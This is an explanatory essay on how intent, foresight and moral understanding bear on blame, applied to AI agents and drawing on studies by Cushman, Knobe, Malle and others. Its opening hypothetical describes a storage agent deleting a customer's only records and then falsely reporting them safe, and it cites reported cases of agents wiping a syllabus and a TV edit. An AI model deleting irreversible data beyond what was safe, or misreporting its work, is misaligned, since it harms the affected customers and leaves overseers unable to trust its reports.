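# Intent and moral understanding in judgments of AI wrongdoing

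## What is the difference between intending harm and understanding that it is wrong?

When someone causes harm, other people usually ask whether the person meant to. They may also ask whether the person understood that the act was wrong. Moral psychologists study how people make these two judgments, and philosophers argue over when each is justified. The two questions are easy to confuse because most adults who hurt somebody on purpose also know that they should not. AI agents are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps and act through tools, such as a file system or an email account. The difference is harder to ignore in their case because they may have goals without understanding right and wrong.

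In a hypothetical case, a firm that stores files for other businesses tells an AI agent to cut its storage costs and gives it permission to move and delete data. The agent deletes a large folder that nobody has opened for over a year. The folder held the only copy of a customer's records. When a manager asks about that customer, the agent reports that the records are safe.

Tom's Hardware has reported similar incidents. *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes an agent that also erased a year of lecture notes. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season.

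The storage story describes what the agent did and what resulted, but not the agent's state of mind, if it has one. It leaves open whether the agent intended the loss, whether it foresaw the loss, whether it understood that deleting the records and misreporting them were wrong, and whether it can feel anything, such as remorse.

### Aim, foresight, understanding and feeling

To intend an outcome is to have it as a goal, or as a chosen means to a goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the standard example of two bombers. A terror bomber kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve. A tactical bomber attacks a military target and foresees that civilians nearby will die. Both may cause the same number of deaths with equal certainty, but only the terror bomber intends them. A storage agent that wiped an expensive customer's records to make the customer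 leave would resemble the terror bomber, because its plan depends on the loss. An agent that wiped them only to free disk space would be closer to the tactical bomber.

Some harms are so close to an agent's chosen means that it seems artificial to call them side effects. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and they have no agreed way to draw the line. In the storage case, the agent clearly intended to delete the folder, because that was its chosen means. But when the folder holds the only copy of the records, deleting it and losing them are very nearly one event, so whether the agent intended the customer's loss may stay arguable even with every log available. Formal definitions of intent try to settle such cases, with mixed results. Intending a harm also doesn't prove wrongdoing. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient's life intends the damage but acts rightly.

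Foresight is the factual knowledge or expectation that an act will or may cause a certain outcome. The storage agent foresaw the loss if it searched for a backup, found none and went ahead, but not if it assumed that a backup existed. Expectation is enough here, even without strict knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) repeats the philosopher Gideon Rosen's case of Dorfman, who puts arsenic in his wife's tea. He bought it from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic, so he had no good grounds for believing that the tea would kill her. He believed it anyway, and correctly, and he seems no less to blame than a poisoner with a reliable supplier, though some philosophers require the belief to be reasonable. Harm that is merely foreseen is not thereby excused. The entry on double effect states that the tactical bomber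 may still be responsible for the deaths, and that plausible versions of the doctrine require him to minimize them.

Moral understanding is grasping that an act is wrong and why, and being able to use that grasp in new cases. Developmental psychologists look for it by asking three-year-olds whether hitting would be all right if the teacher allowed it. The children say it would still be wrong, "because it hurts", but that calling the teacher by her first name is fine if she agrees. They still judge hitting to be wrong when no rule forbids it, which is good evidence that they understand the reason as well as the rule. According to *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction*, more than 100 studies in this tradition point to a real, if early, capacity for moral judgment in preschoolers.

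Good behaviour alone is much weaker evidence. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving vehicle. A person can judge whether its path avoided the worse harm, but cannot tell from the path whether the vehicle represented the competing harms or noticed a dilemma. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) calls acting in accord with norms "moral conformity", and requires more before crediting a system with its own morality, including principles it was not given and fresh responses to new cases. Suppose the storage firm bans deleting any file that has no backup. An agent could follow that rule perfectly and still overwrite the same records with an unreadable compressed version to save space. An agent that understood why the deletion was wrong would see that overwriting the records is also wrong.

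The question about remorse concerns experience. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, describes subjective experience as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including perceiving things and feeling pleasure or pain. Some philosophers doubt that this question can be separated from the question of intent. *Empathizing and Sympathizing With Robots* holds that willing and intending are themselves kinds of experience, so something incapable of experience cannot intend in the way that humans do. If that is right, an agent that feels nothing cannot have meant to delete anything. *Artificial Persons* (2026) collects several recent arguments for the opposing view, including Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's case that AI systems may have beliefs and desires without consciousness, and Simonelli's account of how a system could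 understand concepts without being sentient. The disagreement is partly about what "intend" means. If intending an outcome requires only having it as a goal or a chosen means, then intent doesn't require feeling, and it makes sense to look for it in a system whose capacity for experience is unknown.

The agent's false report is a second act and should be judged separately from the deletion. The agent may have deleted the folder by mistake and then misled the manager on purpose, to stop anyone from undoing its work. Or it may have deleted the folder on purpose and then given a false report by mistake, because it relied on an outdated file list.

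### Two senses of "it knew"

When someone says after an incident like this that the agent knew, they may mean that it knew what would happen or that it knew its action was wrong.

A person can know what they are doing to someone without understanding that it is wrong. The *Epistemic Condition* entry gives the example of John, who presses a wall button that starts the treadmill under Mary, causing her to fall and break an arm. John might mistake the button for a light switch or not realise that Mary is standing on the belt, in which case he does not know what he is doing to her. Or he might know exactly what the button does and where Mary is, but see nothing wrong in pressing it. Philosophers debate these two kinds of ignorance separately. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* identifies the two main debates in the field as whether blame requires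 awareness of wrongdoing and whether responsibility for consequences requires foreseeing them. English law has made the distinction since M'Naghten's Case in 1843. The insanity test from that case depends on whether the accused knew the nature and quality of the act and, if so, whether he knew that it was wrong.

People confuse the two partly because they overlap. Suppose John believes that pressing the button will hurt Mary. His belief is a factual expectation, but it is also awareness of what makes the act wrong. Philosophers call this *de re* moral awareness and contrast it with *de dicto* awareness, which is the belief specifically that the act is wrong. They disagree about which of the two blame requires. Whether a failure of moral understanding excuses someone is a separate dispute. If the storage agent logged that no backup existed and that the customer would lose its records, the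 entry would show that the agent foresaw the harm and was aware of the fact that made the act wrong. It would not show that the agent took that fact as a reason to stop.

### How intent and moral understanding come apart

Since each can be present without the other, there are four combinations, and human life supplies an example of each.

| | Understands that the act is wrong | Does not understand that the act is wrong |
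|---|---|---|
| **Intends the harm** | The ordinary wrongdoer, who poisons a relative for money | The small child who hits on purpose |
| **Does not intend the harm** | The careless adult, who forgets a child's food allergy | The sleepwalker who attacks someone |

The small child is a less straightforward case than the table suggests. The psychologist Audun Dahl filmed 26 children at home when they were 14, 19 and 24 months old. Jarrett (2015) reports in *Most acts of aggression by toddlers are unprovoked* that 49% of their uses of force against others were unprovoked, 43% were provoked, and 8% were accidents. A toddler who hits a sibling to get a toy back plainly means to hit, but may not mean to cause pain. Dahl avoids the word "aggression" because he thinks intent to harm is "difficult or impossible to assess in infants". The example works best for a child of about two who clearly means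 to hurt and has not yet learned what is wrong with it. Dahl (2016) explains in *Mothers’ Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions* that a child who falls off the couch gets hurt and becomes wary, whereas a child who hits someone feels no pain and so depends on other people's reactions to learn that hitting is wrong. Children reach that judgment by about three, so they do not stay in this cell of the table for long.

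The example of the careless adult comes from the *Epistemic Condition* entry, in which a babysitter forgets an infant's dietary restrictions and feeds her something she is allergic to. The babysitter does not want to cause harm or foresee any at that moment. She knows it is wrong to give a baby dangerous food but does not apply that understanding, which is why many philosophers think she is to blame despite having had no bad thought. Others hold that blame requires a conscious belief at the time of acting, and would excuse her unless she was already at fault for forgetting.

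*R. v. Parks* (1992) is a real and much-discussed case about sleepwalking. One night in May 1987, Kenneth Parks, aged 23, drove 23 kilometres to the home of his parents-in-law, killed his mother-in-law with a kitchen knife and badly injured his father-in-law. He then drove to a police station and told the officers what he had done. Five expert witnesses testified that he had been sleepwalking, and the prosecution did not contradict them. The jury acquitted him of murder, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal. The court treated sleepwalking as a question of whether he had acted voluntarily at all, which is more basic than whether he intended harm.

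Popat and Winslade (2015), in *While You Were Sleepwalking*, explain such cases by a complete absence of consciousness, though they add that sleepwalkers may be responsible for triggers they can control, such as heavy drinking. Later evidence makes the claim about consciousness look too strong. Cataldi, Stephan and colleagues (2024), in *Shared EEG correlates between non-REM parasomnia experiences and dreams*, woke patients with sleepwalking and related disorders right after an episode and asked what had been going through their minds. Patients reported some experience after 81% of the 57 episodes that ended in an interview. Many had been trying to avert a danger that did not exist; one needed to save ladybugs from dying. These episodes were very different from Parks's drive, since they were mostly brief confused arousals in a laboratory, averaging under half a minute, and no patient left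 the bed. Still, they suggest that a sleepwalker can have experiences, and even some kind of goal, without aiming at the harm that results. The sleepwalker therefore belongs in the bottom right cell because they do not aim at the harm and cannot apply their moral understanding, whether or not their mind is blank.

The table leaves out foresight, which would divide the bottom row again. The tactical bomber and the babysitter both lack intent, but only the bomber foresaw the harm. Without more detail, the storage agent's story fits any of the four cells.

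### Agents, patients and what observers attribute

A moral agent is a being that can do wrong, and a moral patient is a being that can be wronged. According to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), agents have responsibilities, while patients have rights because harm to them matters. Most adults are both, but a newborn is only a patient. The "agent" in "AI agent" is a software engineering term, and it applies to a system whether or not that system is a moral agent. In the storage case, the people who depended on the records are patients. If the AI system has no experiences, then on many views it cannot be wronged.

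Psychologists use "perceived agency" for how far observers think an entity can plan, control itself and act, and "perceived experience" for how far they think it can feel. *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives* describes these as the two dimensions along which people attribute minds. *Increased perception of the experience dimension of the animal mind* summarises a theory by the psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner that links these dimensions to moral roles. In this theory, people credit whoever does good or evil with planning and self-control, and whoever receives it with feelings such as fear and joy.

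All of this concerns attribution, meaning an observer's judgment that an agent has some mental state or capacity, whether or not it does. *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy* similarly distinguishes between a robot being a moral patient, deserving to be one, and being perceived as one. People often treat social robots as if they had intentions or could suffer, regardless of what they would say if asked. A survey can therefore show that most people think the storage agent meant to delete the records, but not whether it actually meant to.

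An AI agent's own words are little evidence of whether it understood that its action was wrong. The agent that erased the law professor's notes wrote, "I deleted your files through my own carelessness." That sounds like a careless adult admitting fault, but a system trained on human writing can produce an apology with or without understanding or regret. Even in people, admitting fault afterward is a poor guide to their state of mind during the event. Parks, for example, told the police that it was all his fault, although he had been asleep at the time.

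This distinction affects how people should respond to the harm. Blaming an agent means judging that it is at fault, not only that it caused the harm, and blaming the storage agent for malice relies on different facts from blaming it for not checking. Punishment also assumes that the agent can undergo the consequences as a person would. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* argues that lowering a system's score or switching it off does not achieve this, in support of keeping responsibility with the people who build and run such systems. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) warns that people may mistake simple censure of a machine for punishment that deters, and so credit the machine with a moral agency it does not have. The right fix also depends on why the agent caused the harm. An agent that did not foresee the loss may need only a reliable check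 for backups, but one that foresaw it and went ahead would pass that check and delete the folder anyway. The customer needs its records back or compensation for them, whatever the agent intended or understood.

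## How do intent and foresight shape blame when people cause harm?

If a human employee, rather than an AI agent, had deleted the customer's records, her colleagues would probably ask whether she meant to lose them and, if not, whether she foresaw that she would. Psychologists have studied for decades how much each answer affects blame. They usually give people a short story about someone who causes harm, change a detail such as what that person wanted or believed, and see how people's judgments change.

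### The everyday idea of acting intentionally

In 1997 Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe asked people to judge how intentional various behaviours were. The raters agreed closely, and including a definition in the instructions made no difference. *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality* (Chandrashekar, Chan and colleagues, 2022) summarises the original result as showing that people share an understanding of intentionality and apply it consistently.

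When Malle and Knobe asked people to define intentional action, they mentioned a desire for an outcome, a belief that the action will lead to it, an intention to perform the action, and awareness of performing it. People's judgments of particular cases also depended on skill. A beginner who aims a dart at the bullseye and hits it by luck wanted to hit it and knew what he was doing, but it sounds odd to say that he hit it intentionally.

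The belief on this list is a form of foresight, so the everyday word "intentionally" covers both intent and foresight. By this definition, the employee lost the records intentionally only if she wanted them gone and expected the deletion to achieve that. Malle and Nelson (2003) contrast this fairly orderly concept with the "bewildering variety" of legal terms for the same states of mind.

### From a bad event to blame

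*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) presents the Path Model of Blame, which describes what observers want to know and in what order. An observer first notices an event that violates a norm, such as the loss of a customer's records, and then asks what caused it. If lightning destroyed the disk that held the records, the observer may be angry but has nobody to blame. If an employee caused the loss, the observer asks whether she did it intentionally, and the inquiry then takes one of two paths depending on the answer.

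If she destroyed the data intentionally, the observer looks at her reasons. Obeying a court order would excuse her almost entirely, while a grudge against the customer would bring the most blame. If the loss was unintentional, the observer considers whether she should have prevented it and whether she could have. She may have had no obligation to check the backups because they were another department's job. Or she may have had the obligation but been unable to foresee the loss because the system wrongly showed that a backup existed. In the model, unintentional harm draws blame only when the observer thinks the person had both the obligation and the capacity to prevent it.

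Foresight therefore helps to make an act intentional on the first path and shows that the person had a chance to stop on the second.

Malle and colleagues tested the order in which people seek information by describing bad events and letting participants ask whatever they liked. People mostly asked first about causes, then about intentionality once they knew someone had caused the event, then about reasons once they knew the act was intentional. The pattern held when participants were instead offered pieces of information and had two seconds to accept or refuse each one. In another experiment, participants read that Eric broke Monica's arm, which most people assume was an accident. They revised their blame more slowly after learning his reason than after learning whether he could have prevented it. The model predicts this difference if learning his reason meant they had to go back and switch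 from the path for unintentional acts to the one for intentional acts.

These tests all come from the laboratory that proposed the model. There is also little direct evidence about obligation, because most experiments use characters who obviously had one. In an exception from 1986, Hamilton reported that people blame those higher in a hierarchy more for bad outcomes.

In *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, Alicke (2000) argues that observers react to a harmful event at once, and that an unfavourable reaction leads them to review the evidence in a way that supports blame. In one of his experiments, participants judged a driver more responsible for a crash when he was speeding home to hide cocaine than when he was speeding home to hide a present for his parents. Malle and colleagues reply that a man hiding drugs may well drive more carelessly, and that Alicke did not measure whether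 participants assumed this.

In four studies by Monroe and Malle, people lowered their blame after hearing mitigating facts as readily as they raised it after hearing aggravating ones. If they were simply looking for someone to condemn, they should have resisted the mitigating facts. This is good evidence that people aren't always looking for someone to blame, though it doesn't rule out Alicke's process in cases that make people angrier than a short written story does.

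### Wrongness, punishment and luck

*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) begins with two friends who drive home drunk from the same bar. One skids into a tree and the other into a child. In Massachusetts at the time, the first could expect a $250 fine and the second at least two and a half years in prison. Many people feel that the two men did equally wrong but should not receive the same punishment.

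Cushman tested whether people judge wrongness and punishment by different rules. In one of his stories, Jenny is welding metal in a sculpture class while her partner holds the other piece. The story states whether she thinks the heat will burn her partner's hand, whether she wants it to, and whether it does. Cushman used all eight combinations of these details, in eight different settings. He asked each group of 160 online volunteers one of four questions. The table gives the share of the variation in average ratings that each detail explained.

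| Question | Belief that the act would cause harm | Desire to cause harm | Whether harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame is deserved? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment is deserved? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Outcomes hardly affected how wrong people judged an act to be, but they mattered a good deal for blame and punishment. Believing that an act would cause harm counted for more than wanting it to in every row. Cushman explains that serving a guest a cake you believe is poisoned is wrong even if you wish the guest no harm, whereas serving an ordinary-looking cake does not become wrong merely because you hope it is poisoned.

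The percentages are averages across many people, so they hide disagreement between individuals, and they would have been different if the story had described a milder burn or a vaguer belief. Cushman also admits that participants may have inferred desire from belief. If Jenny expects to burn her partner and welds anyway, participants may think she wants to. His "desire" is also not quite the same as intent, since Jenny can want to hurt her partner without welding for that purpose.

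In a further experiment, participants were more likely to give a would-be killer no prison time when his intended victim died of an unrelated cause. Brown, a runner, sprinkles poppy seeds on his rival Smith's salad, wrongly believing that Smith is fatally allergic to them. In one version Smith is unharmed. In the other he dies of an allergy to hazelnuts that were already in the salad. Brown's plan and his failure are the same in both, yet 34.5% of participants gave him no prison time when Smith died, against 19.5% when Smith lived. In a second sample the gap was wider, at 45% against 16%. Among those who did punish him, sentences did not reliably differ between the two versions.

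Cushman explains this with two processes. In one, people start from a harm and look for whoever caused it. In the other, they start from an act and consider the mental state of the person who did it. When Smith dies, people looking for the cause find the hazelnuts, and some clear Brown without weighing what he tried to do. When Smith lives, there is no harm to trace, so people judge Brown mainly by his plan. The hazelnut result comes from a single pair of stories, but Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) cite wider evidence that adults remain sensitive to outcomes, sometimes even when nobody intended harm. This fits the idea that an outcome-based process persists from childhood. Malle and colleagues object that the account does not explain why some accidents attract much more blame than others. In their model, the difference depends on what the person should and could have done.

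Attempts and accidents show most clearly how belief and outcome each affect blame, because in these cases the two conflict. In a story the psychologist Liane Young has often used, Grace stirs white powder into someone's coffee. She may believe it is sugar or poison, and it may turn out to be either. In *The neural basis of the interaction between theory of mind and moral judgment*, Young, Cushman and colleagues (2007) scanned participants' brains as they judged cases like this. Participants condemned attempted harm even though nobody was hurt. Those cases also produced the strongest response in the right temporoparietal junction, a region earlier research had linked to thinking about other people's beliefs.

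Young (2011) notes that people usually judge someone who causes harm by accident as morally worse than someone with the same innocent intention and better luck. One possible reason is that the person who caused the harm also held a false belief. If Grace poisons someone because she mistook a powder for sugar, observers may suspect that she should have checked. Malle and colleagues describe a 2010 study by Young, Nichols and Saxe that separated the effect of the outcome from the effect of the false belief. People thought false beliefs less justified than true ones whatever the outcome, and when the belief was false in both versions, they assigned the same blame for bad and neutral outcomes. Some of the extra blame for accidents may therefore be for carelessness rather than bad luck. Kupfer (2026), in *Mental states*, reviews this literature and calls reasoning from an outcome to the state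 of mind behind it "backwards inference".

People also differ in how far they let an innocent belief excuse an accident. Young and Saxe (2009), in *Innocent intentions*, found that readiness to forgive accidental harm correlated with neural activity. The importance of intent is undisputed for ordinary harm, but Young and Saxe (2011) found that innocent intentions excuse less when an offence violates purity, as with incest or taboo food, than when it injures someone. *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026) confirms this difference in a close replication with carefully controlled stories, but finds it small.

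### When foreseen harm counts as intentional

Philosophers distinguish harm as a means from harm as a side effect, and everyday judgments reflect this distinction. Cushman and Young (2011) found that people judge harm more severely when it is a necessary means to some good than when it is a side effect, largely because they see it as more intentional. On this account, people first decide what was intentional and then judge it morally. An earlier experiment suggests that moral judgments also influence judgments of intent.

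Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories about a company chairman. In the first, a vice-president tells him that a new program will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants profit. The program goes ahead and harms the environment. The second story replaces "harm" with "help", so the chairman's foresight and indifference are the same in both. Of those who read about harm, 82% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Of those who read about help, 77% said that he did not help it intentionally.

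Knobe found a similar split when he asked 42 people about a lieutenant who knowingly sends soldiers into, or out of, the line of fire. Across both experiments, participants' ratings averaged 4.8 out of 6 for blame and only 1.4 for praise.

The result has replicated well. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two successful replications, including a large multi-laboratory project that found a somewhat stronger effect than Knobe did. In *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) gave the chairman story to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. In the harm version, 90.5% called the side effect intentional, compared with 7.5% in the help version. The gap was about 20 percentage points smaller among first-generation immigrants than among native Germans, and it was larger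 among managers.

At least one study failed to replicate the Knobe effect. In *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, Rasouli Manesh gave each of 416 Iranian university students one of sixteen stories. Only 26 students read each story, and the stories varied, so it is hard to tell whether the result was due to the population or the stories.

Researchers still disagree about why the effect occurs. *The Knobe Effect*, an overview of the debate, divides the explanations into those that appeal to the everyday concept of intentional action and those that do not. Knobe, who belongs to the first group, thinks that moral judgment is part of how people apply the word "intentionally". In a later version, he and Philip Pettit suggest that people compare the chairman's attitude with the one he ought to have. On their account, because he ought to be reluctant to harm the environment and ought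 to want to help it, his indifference is enough for people to say he harmed it intentionally but not enough for them to say he helped it intentionally.

One rival explanation listed by Kirfel and Phillips (2022) comes from the philosopher Edouard Machery's *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action* (2008). Machery thinks that people see the harm as a cost the chairman accepts in exchange for profit. Similarly, a traveller who buys a ticket home pays the fare intentionally, although she doesn't want to part with the money. Help is not a cost, so people don't see the chairman as accepting it in that way. If Machery is right, the effect has little to do with morality.

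Alicke's theory suggests that people may instead want to blame the chairman and call the harm intentional to justify doing so. Others, including Adams and Steadman, point to how people use words in conversation. They argue that "no, not intentionally" sounds like an excuse, so participants say yes to avoid excusing him.

All of these explanations predict the same split, so the percentages cannot be used to choose between them. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues doubt that a single explanation covers everyone, because the effect varies between groups. In their data, people assigned a fair amount of blame for a harm that the chairman foresaw and was indifferent to, even when they did not regard it as intentional. The 110 respondents who said that he had not harmed the environment intentionally still rated his blame at 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 5.3 from the rest.

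Knobe's result is better evidence about how people use the word "intentionally" than about whether they can separate intent from foresight, though it is sometimes taken to show that they cannot. Knobe and Burra (2006), in *The Folk Concepts of Intention and Intentional Action*, report that people apply the noun "intention" according to what they think was in the agent's mind, while their use of "intentionally" also depends on whether they think the behaviour was good or bad. People who know that harm was not the goal may therefore still answer yes when a survey asks whether a chairman, or a robot in his place, harmed something "intentionally". Asking what the agent was trying to achieve is a safer way to measure intent.

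### How finely people grade foresight

Cushman's characters either expected harm or did not, but real people often think harm is more or less likely. Most American states have adopted or borrowed from a code that grades guilty states of mind into four levels. Roughly, people act purposefully if they aim at the harm, knowingly if they are practically certain of it, recklessly if they consciously run a substantial risk of it, and negligently if they fail to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed.

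Shen, Hoffman and colleagues (2011), in *Sorting Guilty Minds*, tested whether lay people distinguish the same grades. They wrote thirty stories about a man named John, with harms ranging from trivial to fatal. Each story had five versions, one for each grade and one in which John is blameless. Only the middle sentence changed. In a "knowing" example from lecture slides by Hoffman, a Denver judge, John is in a rush and makes his roommate a sandwich with meat he is almost positive has gone rotten. Each participant read one version of each story and rated how much John should be punished, from 0 to 9.

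Participants punished purposeful harm the most, negligent harm much less and blameless harm the least, at every level of severity. Their ratings for knowing and reckless harm differed significantly in only six of the thirty stories, and in one of those six they punished reckless harm more. Showing participants the legal definitions, even throughout the task, did not help them distinguish the two. The team also asked 201 people to sort the stories by state of mind, and concluded that lay people can identify purposeful, negligent and blameless conduct but cannot reliably separate knowing from reckless conduct.

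Whether a killer acted knowingly or recklessly can make a large difference to the sentence. Hoffman's slides list Colorado's penalties as 16 to 48 years in prison for killing someone knowingly, and probation or two to six years in prison for doing so recklessly.

People may be able to distinguish knowing harm from reckless harm when they can compare the two. In earlier experiments by Robinson and Darley, participants punished knowing offenders more than reckless ones, but they read all the versions of each case together, which made the contrast obvious. *Contrasting Guilty Minds* asks whether lay people's understanding of "knowingly" and "recklessly" depends on which other terms they have in mind. The distinction is also more than a legal convention, since *Predicting the knowledge-recklessness boundary in the human brain* (Vilares, Wesley and colleagues, 2017) used brain scans to predict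 with high accuracy which of the two states a person was in. Observers notice whether someone foresaw a harm, but they pay little attention to how certain that person was unless they have a comparison in front of them.

### An actor who knows right from wrong

The people in these stories all seem to be ordinary adults, and nothing suggests they cannot tell right from wrong. The belief that Cushman varies is about heat travelling through metal. Knobe's chairman does not care about the environment, which is different from failing to understand why harming it would be wrong. Shen and colleagues used five kinds of phrase to signal that John was blameless, which describe accidents, unavoidable or involuntary acts, and honest mistakes. None describes a man who knows what he is doing to someone but cannot understand that it is wrong.

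The Path Model treats moral understanding as a precondition for blame. Malle and colleagues say that a person is a proper target of blame only if they can understand norms, remember them and adjust to them. They cite evidence that observers blame people much less, or not at all, when infancy or certain mental illnesses remove that ability. Their experiments on the model, however, varied causes, intentions, reasons and the chance to prevent harm.

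They also review research that measures people's grasp of norms directly, including studies of psychopaths and of patients with frontal lobe damage. But in those studies the participants judge other people's behaviour, and nobody judges how much the participants themselves are to blame. In Cushman's study, which found that belief matters more than desire, Jenny presumably knows that burning someone's hand is wrong. His participants likewise never judged a Jenny who expected the burn and saw nothing wrong with it.

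## Does failing to understand that an act is wrong excuse it?

Philosophers disagree about whether Jenny would deserve less blame if she had seen nothing wrong with the burn. The answer depends on what it takes to understand that an act is wrong and on what people are doing when they blame someone.

### What moral understanding requires

A student may learn from her teacher that plagiarism is wrong because it is a kind of stealing. In a 2009 paper, the philosopher Alison Hills argued that she may know this and still not understand why plagiarism is wrong. For Hills, understanding is a set of abilities. Someone who has it can follow another person's explanation and give one in their own words. If they learn only that an act is a form of stealing, they can work out that it is probably wrong, and if they learn only that it is wrong, they can supply the reason. They can also do this in similar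 cases. A student with these abilities would see the problem with passing off a friend's unpublished idea as her own, even if the teacher had only mentioned copied text.

Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, gives a simpler account in which moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong. She thinks Hills's list is too narrow, partly because it cannot explain why first-hand experience matters. Someone who has been publicly humiliated may understand better what is wrong with humiliating people, yet be no better at explaining it. *Idealization in Moral Understanding* points out that on Sliwa's account, even a gut feeling that something is wrong can count as moral understanding. Riaz (2014), in *Moral understanding and knowledge*, similarly argues that to understand why an act is wrong is just to know why it is wrong.

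These accounts classify some people differently. A man who reliably recoils from cruelty but can't say why it is wrong understands a good deal by Sliwa's standard and little by Hills's. Another man might explain perfectly why cruelty is wrong and extend the explanation to new examples, yet never treat its wrongness as a reason to stop being cruel. Some philosophers therefore think moral understanding also requires seeing how an act's wrongness bears on what to do. Much of the dispute about psychopaths is about whether they resemble the second man.

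### The argument for excuse

The main argument for excusing people who lack moral understanding has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To blame someone is to make a moral demand of them, roughly that they should have treated others with more regard.
2. A moral demand is appropriate only if the person is able to grasp it.
3. This person is not able to grasp it.
4. So it is not appropriate to blame this person.

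The idea that blame involves a demand goes back to the philosopher P. F. Strawson. He argued in 1962 that people expect goodwill from one another, and that when they resent an injury, they are reacting to the ill will or indifference behind it. If blame makes a demand of someone, it seems to require someone who can understand the demand. Resentment and its consequences are also unpleasant, and it seems unfair to impose them on someone for missing a reason he could not have seen.

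People do blame the dead, who cannot respond to any demand. Defenders of the argument can answer that blame depends on whether the person could have understood the demand when he acted. A tyrant who understood what he was doing to his victims can still be blamed after his death.

A harder question is what the person must be able to grasp. A psychopath may know that assault is against the law. Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, reports that some philosophers think knowingly breaking the law is enough for at least some responsibility. Others reply that most conventional rules matter for moral reasons. Jumping a queue, for example, is wrong partly because other people have planned around the rule and will be upset. Someone who cannot see why upsetting people matters would then deserve only as much blame as someone who breaks a trivial convention, such as a rule of fashion. On this view,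 grasping a moral demand means seeing that harm to others counts against an act, not just knowing that the act is forbidden.

### JoJo, and the difference between "cannot" and "does not"

The philosopher Susan Wolf invented the best-known example of someone who may be unable to grasp moral demands. JoJo is the favourite son of Jo the First, a sadistic dictator of a small country. He spends his childhood at his father's side, admires him and adopts his values. As an adult, he has people imprisoned, tortured or killed on a whim. Nobody forces him to, and when he asks himself whether he wants to be this sort of person, he firmly answers yes.

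Wolf used JoJo against a family of theories she called the deep self view. On this view, a person is responsible for an action if his will governs the action and his deepest desires or values govern his will. This explains why a kleptomaniac may be less responsible for a theft, because she acts on a desire she disowns. But JoJo fully endorses his cruelty, so the view implies that he is responsible. Wolf thought his responsibility "dubious at best", because it is unclear whether anyone with that childhood could have turned out differently. She therefore added a condition, borrowed from the law of insanity, that the deep self must be sane, meaning able to know right from wrong. She applied the same reasoning to Nazis, slaveholders and male chauvinists whose societies gave them mistaken values they could not help having, and concluded that they were not fully responsible either.

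Faraci and Shoemaker (2010), in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, reply that Wolf has shown only that JoJo does not know torture is wrong. He may still be able to learn this, as people can with many things they don't know. JoJo seems to have the ordinary idea that some things are to be done and others are not, but he is mistaken about which are which. His isolation could explain the mistake without any defect in his ability to learn.

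They do think his ignorance is unusually deep. Most people who offend out of moral ignorance are wrong about a particular act. A traveller who doesn't know that a gesture is an insult in the country she is visiting will apologise when she finds out, because she already believes it is wrong to insult people. JoJo means to treat the peasants with ill will and doesn't know that ill will is wrong, so telling him that they feel insulted would give him no reason to apologise.

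If JoJo is merely ignorant, excusing him requires the further claim that such ignorance excuses even someone who is able to learn. Gideon Rosen, whose case of Dorfman and the arsenic appeared earlier, defends that claim. He thinks moral ignorance excuses in the same way as factual ignorance. A nurse who gives a patient a drug that someone else mislabelled is not to blame for the harm unless she is to blame for not knowing. Rosen argues that the same holds for a slave owner in the ancient Near East who grew up where everyone took slavery for granted and had no particular reason to question it. On his view, the owner is to blame only if his ignorance results from an earlier blameworthy failure, such as ignoring doubts that he knew he should look into. He must have known that this earlier failure was wrong, or it must have resulted from another failure that he knew was wrong. Since observers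 can rarely trace a wrong back to such a knowing failure, Rosen concludes that they can rarely be confident that anyone is to blame.

Elizabeth Harman rejects the comparison with factual ignorance. One of her examples is a Mafia member who sincerely believes that loyalty to his "family" requires him to kill innocent people to protect its business. Few people would excuse him because he was sincere. Harman argues that this is because someone who knows the relevant facts about his victims, and still believes that he may kill them, does not care enough about what matters morally. The nurse's false belief does not show a lack of care, because even someone who cared about the patient as much as possible could hold it.

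Rosen and Harman therefore disagree mainly about whether a moral belief can be a fault in itself, or only the result of an earlier fault. Harman's view fits the Mafia member better, since the Mafia member lives among people who could tell him that killing is wrong. Rosen's view is more attractive for the slave owner, who would have needed exceptional insight to see that slavery was wrong when hardly anyone around him had considered the idea. JoJo falls between them, because his society teaches him that cruelty is admirable, but he sees its effects on his victims up close.

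### What psychopaths know

Psychopathy is a group of personality traits that includes superficial charm, poor impulse control, and a lack of empathy and guilt. Philosophers who want to excuse psychopaths explain their moral failings differently from how Wolf explains JoJo's. They suggest that psychopaths cannot see what is bad about causing distress because they feel nothing when others suffer. Researchers can test this claim because it is about real people.

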